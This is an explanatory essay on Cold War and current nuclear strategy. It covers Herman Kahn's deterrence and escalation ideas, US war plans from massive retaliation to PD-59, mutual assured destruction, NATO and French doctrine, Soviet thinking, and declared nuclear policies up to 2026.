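Schelling treated the risk of nuclear war as something governments could bargain with. Herman Kahn asked what a government should do if war broke out. He turned twelve hours of lectures at Princeton into *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies. The mathematician James Newman, reviewing it in Scientific American, called it a moral tract on mass murder.

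Kahn thought deterrence might fail, and that people believed all-out war was impossible mainly because they wanted to. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, includes Kahn's remark that he only wished he could agree with them.

### Three kinds of deterrence

In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished three types of deterrence. Type I prevents a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses the threat of strategic attack to prevent other extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe. Type III makes smaller provocations unprofitable through limited, tit-for-tat responses.

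Kahn thought the United States was neglecting Type II deterrence. To defend West Germany, an American president might have to attack the Soviet Union first and then absorb a strike from whatever Soviet weapons survived. A country unwilling to accept that retaliation, Kahn wrote, had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty with the Soviet Union, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it.

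Kahn asked many Americans how many of their own people they would be willing to lose to honour the promise to defend Europe. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most answers fell between 10 and 60 million. If Soviet retaliation would kill 100 million, the threat to go to war for Europe is empty even by the highest of those answers. It becomes believable if striking Soviet bases first, evacuating cities and sheltering people from fallout would cut the deaths to 40 million. But a short conversation in peacetime is weak evidence of what a president would do, and Soviet leaders would have to believe the figures too.

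Kahn also proposed a threat that the United States could carry out without going to war. If the Soviet Union forced the West out of Berlin, the United States could double its military spending to about $100 billion a year, leaving the Soviet Union worse off overall. He based the idea on the Korean War. At a hearing published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), he recalled that Congress had been arguing in June 1950 over whether to spend $15, $16 or $17 billion on defence, but had authorised $60 billion within a year of North Korea's invasion. A threat to rearm is easy to believe, but rearming would not have regained West Berlin.

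### "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states"

The best-known table in *On Thermonuclear War* has this title. It pairs numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover. The middle column, added here, gives the dead as a share of the 1960 population of about 180 million.

| Dead | Share of population | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
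| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives. The Hoover Institution quotes his statement that "disasters come in very different sizes". A shelter programme that reduced deaths from 40 million to 20 million would save 20 million people, even though either war would be the worst disaster in American history.

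That reasoning is hard to fault, but the recovery times are much less well supported. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. But it came out of that war with a working government and much of its industry beyond the reach of German troops. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment found in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after a nuclear war. It also judged that the effects nobody can calculate in advance matter at least as much as those analysts try to count.

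The same study gives Kahn some support. According to a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, even a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances. However, they would have to organise themselves and restart production before their stocks ran out, with too few people who had certain industrial and technical skills. If they failed, the economy might never recover, a possibility that a table of recovery times leaves out.

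### What civil defence was for

Kahn's estimates drew on a study he led at RAND. According to RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), protecting civilians could make a nuclear war less catastrophic and give the country more freedom in its peacetime foreign policy. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958), Kahn proposed starting with about $500 million.

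The record of a 1959 congressional hearing, *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, itemizes the sum. The largest item, $150 million, was for finding existing buildings that gave protection from fallout and stocking them with basic supplies such as buckets and candy bars. Another $100 million would buy radiation meters so that survivors could tell where it was safe to work. The plan also included a part-time corps of 200,000 people trained to run evacuations and clear debris. Less than $200 million would go to research, before anyone decided whether to spend billions on shelters. Kahn thought it plausible that the United States could be an acceptable place to live a year after a war, but he conceded that the uncertainties were large enough to put survival in doubt.

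Kahn never claimed that civil defence could protect cities from a surprise attack aimed at their inhabitants. In 1976 he told Congress that the most important job of civil defence was perhaps to protect people who were not targets. He was ready to accept that protecting them weakened deterrence, but he still wanted to do it. He recalled polls from around 1960 in which nearly all analysts agreed that a surprise attack on cities was the least likely way for a war to start, yet said they gave 90% of their effort to studying it. Kahn expected days or weeks of tension before a war, so people would get warning from the newspapers.

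Cheap fallout protection was probably good value against the small Soviet missile force of 1960. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles, and a fallout shelter does little to protect someone close to an explosion. An enemy may also take an evacuation as a sign that an attack is coming and strike first.

### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. To show why control mattered, he imagined a device that had most of the other qualities. In his example, the United States could spend $10 billion to bury a machine able to kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer. The computer would set off the machine if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Apart from the risk of programming errors, this would seem to be the ideal Type I deterrent.

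In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn extended the idea to lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and programme the computer to blow up the world if the Soviets violated it. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a machine.

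Kahn rejected the device because it would kill too many people, too automatically, if deterrence failed. He was surprised that everyone he asked rejected it too. He then described a "Homicide Pact Machine", an arrangement under which each country would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. It had many of the same faults, but Kahn noted that people did not find it bizarre, since it was close to what many of them already considered sound policy. His former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg, in an account published by WTTW, says that Stanley Kubrick took the first device from Kahn for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. Many people have since assumed that Kahn was in favour of it.

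### The 44 rungs

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described a ladder of 44 steps that might lie between a diplomatic quarrel and the end of both societies, and divided them into seven groups. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces the ladder.

| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | What changes at the start of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | The two sides begin to use the language of crisis |
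| 4–9 | Traditional crises | They stop trying not to rock the boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Nuclear war no longer seems unthinkable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | One side deliberately uses nuclear weapons |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Attacks reach a superpower's homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | All-out war begins, but the attackers try to limit harm to civilians |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Cities become targets in a general war |

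The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in the magazine Prospect, counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons from rung 15 upwards. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to inventing scenarios, and did not think a crisis had to go through the rungs in order. He also suggested picturing a department store lift, which can stop at any floor or skip several. Researchers have since adapted the ladder to score how aggressively language models behave in simulated crises.

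Suppose that in 1965 the Soviet Union closes the roads to West Berlin. The president makes a solemn declaration that the city will stay free (rung 3), which makes backing down politically harder. He calls up reserves (rung 6) to show that more force is available and that he will pay for it. American and Soviet tank crews then face each other at a checkpoint (rung 9), testing each other's nerve. When a convoy tries to get through, fighting breaks out and thousands of soldiers die (rung 12). Both sides hold back their nuclear weapons, and each can see that the other is doing so.

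Washington now moves about a fifth of the people out of its cities (rung 17), to show that it takes nuclear war seriously and is reducing its own losses. It explodes a warhead high over empty ocean (rung 18), which frightens people without hurting anyone. If the Soviet army keeps fighting, an American warhead destroys one airfield in Eastern Europe (rung 21), mainly to warn Soviet leaders. Another hits an empty desert inside the Soviet Union (rung 26), to show that Soviet territory is no longer off limits.

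At every step Soviet leaders can give way, match the move or go further. They may also misunderstand the move. The evacuation could look like preparation for a first strike, and they could not be sure that the missile heading for the desert was the only one coming.

Like Schelling, Kahn valued the line between using and not using nuclear weapons. He expected two or three uses to weaken it badly, perhaps permanently, and thought it shortsighted for the United States to cross it for tactical convenience. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, he came to support a policy of no first use. This position is more cautious than his reputation suggests.

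### Escalation dominance

A country has escalation dominance if it would do so well at each higher level of violence that its opponent would gain nothing by moving there. In his last book on nuclear strategy, published in 1984 after his death, Kahn argued that the United States should be strong enough that Soviet leaders would always prefer conciliation to further fighting or escalation. He acknowledged that this required much larger American forces than were needed to destroy Soviet society in retaliation, but he thought they were necessary to defend Western Europe.

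Suppose NATO is losing a conventional war in Europe, and both sides value the possible outcomes as follows, where peace is worth zero to each.

| The war ends after | NATO | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fighting | −20 | +10 |
| Nuclear use on the battlefield | −15 | −10 |
| Attacks on both homelands | −100 | −100 |

NATO would rather use battlefield weapons than lose, because −15 is better than −20. The Soviet Union would then rather stop at −10 than go on to −100. If Soviet leaders foresee this, they compare −10 with zero and do not attack. But if the Soviet Union has better battlefield weapons and NATO's figure in the second row is −25, NATO will not escalate and the invasion succeeds. Supporters of new nuclear weapons often use this reasoning to argue that an enemy might exploit a missing rung on the escalation ladder.

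The calculation assumes that the war stops where both sides want it to. Let $r$ be the chance that battlefield use leads to attacks on both homelands anyway. NATO gains by escalating only if

$$-15(1-r) - 100r > -20, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r < 5/85 \approx 0.06.$$

A 6% risk is enough to cancel the advantage. NATO could accept more risk if it had a larger battlefield lead, but the value of escalation dominance would still depend heavily on how well governments can control a nuclear war.

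### Brodie and the other theorists of limited war

Kahn built on earlier work. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Osgood, in *Limited War*, and Henry Kissinger, in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, argued that relying on all-out war left the United States to choose between catastrophe and retreat. Osgood wanted limited political aims to keep the fighting limited, while Kissinger went further and thought that small, mobile units could fight with nuclear weapons under rules that spared cities away from the battle. By 1961 Kissinger had largely changed his mind, partly because the Soviet arsenal had grown and partly because the American services and their allies could not agree on what such a war would look like. *War's Logic* (2021) credits Kahn with treating escalation as a form of bargaining with regular steps, but judges that his attempt to reduce the uncertainty of war this way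 largely failed.

West Germans had reason to doubt that a nuclear war on their territory would be limited in its effects on them. In June 1955, aircraft in the NATO exercise Carte Blanche simulated dropping 335 nuclear bombs, most of them on Germany. The estimated toll, excluding fallout, was 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded.

Brodie defended the battlefield use of nuclear weapons ten years later, during his quarrel with RAND's former analysts over NATO's conventional forces. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Brodie (1965) attacked the idea of a "firebreak" between conventional and nuclear weapons. He argued that a firebreak works only if the enemy respects it too, and that letting a conventional war grow large is itself dangerous. He added that a good reason to avoid nuclear weapons does not prove that using one will set off uncontrolled escalation. He thought people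 fear these weapons so much that they may be less likely to respond to one automatically, so a few nuclear explosions might shock an attacker into stopping.

Brodie wanted the decision to use nuclear weapons to depend on what the enemy seemed to be trying to do, not on whether it had crossed some line. He thought officers could usually tell a probe from a determined invasion. His evidence was that Soviet leaders had not pushed too hard over Berlin and had withdrawn quickly from Cuba. But nobody used a nuclear weapon in those crises, so they don't show much about how the Soviet Union would have responded to one. He also relied on American nuclear superiority, which did not last long. On this question Brodie, who had made averting war the chief purpose of armed force, was more willing than Kahn to start using nuclear weapons.

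### Could anyone keep control?

In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball examined the radars, command posts and radio links that leaders would need to keep a nuclear war limited. He found them much easier to destroy than the missiles and submarines they served. A single high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage electronics across a continent, and command aircraft could stay airborne for a few days at most. Ball thought control would become very difficult after tens of strategic warheads had exploded, even if each side tried to spare the other's command system. He did not expect more spending to make much difference.

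Planning to fight such a war also makes it harder to limit. Destroying the enemy's headquarters may be the most efficient way to weaken its retaliation, but it removes the people who could order a ceasefire. Soviet doctrine gave such targets a high priority. Governments have improved their satellites and communications since 1981, but they now face cyberattacks and better anti-satellite weapons, so Ball's objection still seems strong.

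Two years later, in June 1983, the Pentagon held a war game in Washington called Proud Prophet, which Schelling helped to design. It used actual American war plans, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, took part in secret. The Pentagon has released only a heavily censored record, so the usual account of how the game ended rests mainly on Paul Bracken, a strategist who participated. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) he writes that NATO's limited nuclear strikes failed to stop the Soviet side, which responded massively, and that the simulated exchange killed half a billion people.

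This was a single game in which Americans played the Soviet leaders, so it cannot show how likely a limited war is to spread. It does show that experienced officials using real plans could fail to keep a war limited. Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009) raises the related worry that leaders might stop choosing rationally once anyone had used nuclear weapons. An early, hostile review of Kahn's book in *The New York Review of Books* described his theory as global chicken-playing.

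### Smoke and famine

Kahn's table of postwar states did not allow for changes in the climate. He died in July 1983, five months before the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published their paper on "nuclear winter". They argued that soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that normally washes it out of the atmosphere, block sunlight for months or longer, and cool the surface enough to ruin harvests.

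In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published a study in *Nature Food* that combined climate, crop and fishery models. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The explosions kill 27 million people, and about 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. In a war between the United States and Russia that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, the explosions kill 360 million people and more than 5 billion have no food by the end of the second year. The researchers assume that international food trade stops, so most of the hungry live in countries that took no part in the war.

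These results depend heavily on how much soot rises. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a similar India–Pakistan war in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had chosen an area with too little to burn. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at nearly every step, from the amount of fuel in a modern city to the effects on food supplies.

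The smoke hypothesis strengthens Kahn's case for sparing cities, because burning them would produce much more soot. But it makes his recovery times for the larger wars much less credible, because they assumed normal weather for American farms. It also weakens the idea that a country could protect itself by fighting well, since a successful attack on the enemy's cities could starve the attacker.

### Refusing to plan

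Kahn's defenders reply that plans are still necessary. If a Soviet missile destroyed one American city, by accident or on purpose, a president with no limited options could only do nothing or start a war that killed everyone. In *On Thermonuclear War* Kahn complained that even experts talked as if the only choices were surrender, preventive war and eventual annihilation. He later argued that it was immoral to rely on deterrence without preparing for it to fail.

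Kahn also thought discussing the subject made people more careful. He used to ask audiences what the president would do if the Soviet Union destroyed New York and nothing else. He believed that in 1960 most would have called for an immediate large attack. By 1965 the overwhelming majority wanted President Johnson to pick up the hot line to Moscow.

This is a strong argument for having ways to stop a war, such as protected communications and forces that do not have to fire quickly. It is a weaker argument for starting to use nuclear weapons in the expectation that the enemy will stop. Ball's findings do not rule out a government ending a war after one or two explosions, but they make it reckless to count on winning a long exchange.

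### Low-yield weapons in 2025 and 2026

The United States still keeps nuclear weapons for limited use. Since late 2019 some of its submarines have carried the W76-2, a warhead with a yield usually estimated at 5 to 8 kilotons, about half that of the Hiroshima bomb or less. In 2018 the government justified it with the missing-rung argument, saying that Russia might expect to win a war by using a few small weapons first, because American leaders could answer only with much larger ones. American aircraft can also carry the B61-12 bomb, whose lowest setting is about 0.3 kilotons. President Biden tried to cancel a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, but Congress kept funding it and in July 2025 provided $2 billion to speed it up. The Navy is due to field it by 2034.

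Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons, with outside estimates ranging from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, and it says it has stationed some in Belarus. In November 2024 President Putin approved a policy that allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack posing a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. Analysts disagree about whether Russia plans to use a small weapon early to make an opponent back down or mainly wants its opponents to think so. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026 and never covered short-range weapons.

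The W76-2 is also hard to use as a signal of restraint, because it flies on the same Trident missile as American warheads of 90 and 455 kilotons. Russian radar operators could not tell which kind was coming until it exploded.

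## What governments adopted, from massive retaliation to assured destruction

The American government announced a nuclear strategy before most of the strategists had published theirs. On 12 January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told an audience in New York that local defences alone could not contain the Communist countries. In the extract in Time's *The New Focus* (1954), he said the United States would depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate instantly" at places of its own choosing. Journalists soon called this massive retaliation.

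### Massive retaliation

The reasons were largely financial. Eisenhower believed that Moscow wanted to bankrupt the United States by stirring up small wars, and Dulles (1954), in *Massive Retaliation*, warned that permanent military spending on such a scale would lead to "practical bankruptcy". A country that promises to stop every attack where it happens needs troops ready in many places, but a single bomber force can threaten retaliation for an attack anywhere. The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to about 1 million in 1956.

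Dulles never mentioned nuclear weapons directly, but his listeners understood that he meant them. Members of Congress and allied governments asked who would decide to retaliate. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* recounts that the administration promised to seek their consent, agreed that it still needed conventional weapons, and conceded that its response would depend on the facts of each case. These answers were sensible, but they made the threat much less automatic.

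The threat was also hard to believe as a response to anything short of a major war. In 1954 Eisenhower considered air strikes to save the French fortress at Dien Bien Phu but decided against them, and Vietnamese Communist forces captured it in May. William Kaufmann, a political scientist who later joined RAND, argued that year that an enemy will believe a threat only if the harm the threatening country would suffer by carrying it out is in proportion to what is at stake. Once Soviet bombers and missiles could reach American cities, the United States could expect enormous harm if it carried out its threat.

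### The first unified war plan

Military planners still prepared for a single huge attack. In late 1960 Eisenhower's administration approved the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, called SIOP-62 because it covered fiscal year 1962. It combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army. The weapon and target figures below come from documents published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified records.

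| | Forces on alert, retaliating | All forces, striking first |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | more than 3,200 |
| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Explosive yield (megatons) | about 2,164 | 7,847 |
| Soviet and Chinese dead, from Navy papers Kaplan saw | 175 million | 285 million |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the White House somewhat lower estimates in June 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the Chiefs expected the full force to kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and more than 2.6 million in Poland. They put the Soviet dead at 54% of a population of 217 million, although 108 million is about 50%. All these estimates are probably too low, because the planners counted mainly the effects of blast, not fire.

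The plan used so many weapons partly because the planners wanted a 95% chance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. Suppose a single weapon has a 70% chance of reaching and destroying its target. Two weapons raise the chance to $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$, so the planners need a third, which raises it to about 97%. The planners also set severe standards for damage, under which destroying a city like Nagasaki would have taken three 80-kiloton weapons, although one 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki in 1945.

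Even so, the Joint Chiefs expected a first strike to severely damage only 42% of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States and its allies. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all the Communist countries alike, so American forces might attack China even if it had not joined the war. Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he left it to his successor.

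### Flexible response and the no-cities speech

President Kennedy's administration wanted options between surrender and carrying out SIOP-62. Under its policy of flexible response, the United States would build up conventional forces to deal with smaller attacks and give the president a choice of several kinds of nuclear strike. Kaufmann, by then at RAND, briefed McNamara in early 1961 on a strategy of striking Soviet forces while sparing Soviet cities, and helped draft the speech that announced it.

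In June 1962 McNamara said in his *No Cities* speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that in a nuclear war the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilians. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society afterwards. Soviet leaders would therefore have a strong reason to leave American cities alone, because they would still have their own cities to lose.

McNamara began to back away from the idea almost at once. Shapley (1993), in her biography *Promise and Power*, says his troubles started with British and French officials, who thought Washington was trying to end their control of their own nuclear weapons. The larger problem was that he seemed to be planning a first strike, since a strategy of destroying the enemy's weapons works best for whoever fires first.

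It also set no limit on spending. Arms Control Wonk (2011) explains that the Soviet Union could respond to more American missiles by building more targets for them, and that many important targets were in or near cities anyway. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

The war plan changed less than the speeches did. The Joint Chiefs added an option to attack only military targets and ways to spare particular countries, but one insider called the revised plan "five choices for massive retaliation". The first revision under McNamara was still massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive (2007).

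### How much destruction was enough?

McNamara needed a standard for when the services should stop buying missiles. Assured destruction measured how much damage American forces could do to Soviet society after absorbing a surprise attack. An official study, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, traces the method to early 1962. McNamara's analysts listed the targets, worked out how many weapons had to reach them, and added enough to cover expected losses.

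The amount of damage McNamara thought sufficient fell over time. In early 1965 he told Congress that the United States should be able to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 his figures were a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on this policy cites, Enthoven and his Pentagon colleague Wayne Smith called the lower figures a judgement by the secretary.

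That judgement relied heavily on the estimates below, which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also reproduces in a report. They assume a Soviet population of 247 million in 1972. The last column, added here, shows how quickly the extra damage declines.

| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet dead (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Extra dead per additional 100 (millions) |
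|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The first weapons would destroy the largest cities, and later ones would hit smaller towns or places already in ruins, so quadrupling the attack from 400 to 1,600 weapons would destroy almost no more industry. This is a good reason not to buy a much larger force, but it is little help in judging what would deter Soviet leaders, since nobody had shown that they would risk losing 15% of their people but not 21%.

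The standard also did not explain the size of the American arsenal. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said that planners had to prepare for the worst plausible case. He also said, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 would be enough. Some of the surplus was insurance against a surprise attack or better Soviet defences, and some of it was political. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that when McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, he chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large".

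### Who called it MAD, and what the word means

McNamara's term was "assured destruction." Donald Brennan added "mutual" so that the initials would spell MAD. Brennan was a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded after leaving RAND. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), he thought it truly mad for two governments to hold each other's populations hostage. He wanted to defend Americans against missiles, and in 1972 he, Kahn and a colleague were still arguing against the policy in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*.

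Writers disagree about when Brennan coined the acronym. The magazine gives 1969 and mentions a New York Times article. Scholars usually cite two articles he wrote for that newspaper on 24 and 25 May 1971, which makes 1971 the safer date. The 1962 date in some accounts is almost certainly too early, since McNamara was then promoting the no-cities strategy. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* credited Brennan with the acronym while it was still new.

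People have since used "MAD" for a condition, a goal and a targeting plan. As a condition, it means each side can destroy the other, whatever either intends. As a goal, it means a government accepts this condition and tries to preserve it, for instance by limiting its own missile defences. As a targeting plan, it means aiming at cities. A government can be in the condition while rejecting both the goal and the plan.

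In an exchange summarised in the Congressional Record, Fred Iklé, a former RAND analyst, attacked American doctrine in 1973 for relying on a massive, instant attack on the Soviet population. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied that the United States had many other options, but that neither technology nor strategy could change the fact that the two countries were each other's hostages. Panofsky's claim, which described a condition rather than the plan Iklé was criticising, has held up better, although Iklé had good reason to find the condition appalling.

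### What the weapons were aimed at

Declassified plans show that the United States never aimed mainly at cities, even when assured destruction was its public standard. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the number of weapons that each of the three first-strike options required in 1971.

| Targets of a pre-emptive attack | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
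| Nuclear forces outside cities, and command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| The same, plus nuclear forces inside cities and 70% of urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |

The largest attack would have sent about three-quarters of its weapons against nuclear forces and command centres. Adding the cities took only another 700 weapons. But a government study completed around the same time found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and so could do little to limit the damage to the United States. Mutual assured destruction therefore still held, even though most of the weapons were aimed at Soviet forces.

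President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger heard a briefing on the plan a week after taking office in January 1969. They thought its attacks were too large for any crisis they might face, and Kissinger called it the "horror strategy". Changing the plan took five years. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered planners to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear attacks. These were meant to end a war early, on acceptable terms, by showing both determination and restraint.

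Some officials doubted this would work. The commander of Strategic Air Command thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. Kissinger expected them to look for excuses not to escalate, but the head of the CIA warned that they might escalate through a misunderstanding. The large attacks also stayed in the plan. Guidance issued that April called for damaging about 70% of the industry that supported the Soviet or Chinese war effort.

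President Carter's advisers found in 1977 that most of the new options were still massive. In July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which Carter (1980) called part of a "countervailing strategy". The strategy was meant to deny Soviet leaders any outcome they could regard as victory. American forces would strike mainly military and command targets, keep weapons in reserve, and use satellites and other sensors to find new targets during the war. One drafter expected such a war to last days or weeks.

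*Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (National Security Archive, 2012) points out that American plans had always given military targets priority, so newspaper reports of PD-59 as a switch from cities to military targets were slightly misleading. The officials behind the directive did not agree about what deterred the Soviet Union. In April 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, both said it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, disagreed.

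### NATO and the French answer

Assured destruction was a credible answer to an attack on American cities, but it did not solve the problem of defending Europe. After years of argument, NATO formally adopted flexible response in late 1967. The alliance would first resist with conventional forces, then use nuclear weapons on the battlefield if it was losing, and keep all-out war as the last resort.

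The allies disagreed about how long a war should stay conventional. American officials wanted a long conventional stage to give them time to avoid a nuclear war, and in December 1963 McNamara pressed European governments to spend more on their own defence (*NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara*, 1963). Many Europeans worried that a larger army would suggest that Washington did not intend to use nuclear weapons at all. A long conventional war would also ruin their countries, so they preferred an early nuclear threat that might prevent any war. NATO settled the disagreement largely by not saying when it would use nuclear weapons first.

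President Charles de Gaulle did not believe that any American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, had nuclear bombers in service by 1964, and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. General Pierre Gallois, the best-known theorist of the French force, argued that a weaker country can deter a much stronger one by threatening damage in proportion to what the stronger country would gain by conquering it. Suppose the Soviet Union valued conquering France at 10 and losing a few of its own large cities at −50. A 20% chance of French retaliation would cancel the expected gain, even if France could never destroy the whole Soviet Union.

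At Ann Arbor, McNamara had called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and not credible. His objection had some force, because France would have been committing suicide by firing at Soviet cities. But an American president who fired at them to defend France would also have been committing suicide, and would have had less reason to do it. France's weapons gave Soviet leaders a second government to worry about, and in 1974 NATO acknowledged that British and French nuclear forces strengthened deterrence.

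### Soviet thinking

*Military Strategy*, a 1962 Soviet textbook edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, said that a world war would be nuclear almost from the start and end decisively in one side's favor. This view had little in common with Schelling's ideas about bargaining or McNamara's fixed levels of damage. American analysts read such books closely, and the review that led to PD-59 concluded that the Soviet Union had a concept of victory even in nuclear war.

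Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, thought his colleagues were giving this literature too much weight. He pointed out that Soviet readers of American military writing could easily conclude that the United States believed in limited nuclear war. Research after the Cold War mostly supports him. Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory and little confidence that their country would survive.

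General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the Soviet General Staff, told American interviewers in the 1990s about a 1972 exercise. Officers had predicted that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button that launched three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise.

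Soviet planners feared nuclear war but did not share American ideas about controlling one. In 1974 the CIA judged that they might prepare for limited nuclear use in Europe or against China, but were less likely to prepare for limited intercontinental attacks. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, although its allies' war plans, made public after 1989, included early nuclear strikes in Europe. Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

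### Declared policies in late 2026

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its declared policy is to consider using them only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic nuclear forces, previewed a new strategy review. They confirmed that the wording of this policy would stay, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

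The planning behind the policy may change more. Colby wants more limited options for regional wars, much as Kissinger did. In his May speech *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby (2026) said that an opponent fighting close to home may care more about the outcome than Americans do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the review may also put less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Supporters of a larger arsenal object that limited threats are believable only from a country that also has the advantage at higher levels of violence, which was Kahn's argument for escalation dominance.

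Russia's published nuclear policy dates from November 2024. It permits nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia or Belarus, and it treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. It also permits nuclear use in response to attacks on facilities that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation. Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers in June 2025 arguably came close to meeting that last condition, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The published conditions are therefore a poor guide to what would make Russia use nuclear weapons.

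China has promised since its first nuclear test in October 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in a November 2025 policy paper. For decades this was easy to believe, because China had a small force and kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. It now has more than 600 warheads, hundreds of new silos and a growing ability to launch after detecting an attack but before the first explosion. These changes don't break the promise, but they give American planners more reason to doubt it. Washington has traditionally refused to acknowledge that the two countries are mutually vulnerable. Colby came close to acknowledging it in August 2026, when he said that because both have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to dominate absolutely.

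## When fear of attack makes war or arms racing more likely

A government that sincerely promises never to use nuclear weapons first may still do so if it becomes convinced that the other side is about to. Schelling compared this to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could attack for the same reason.

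### Strike or wait

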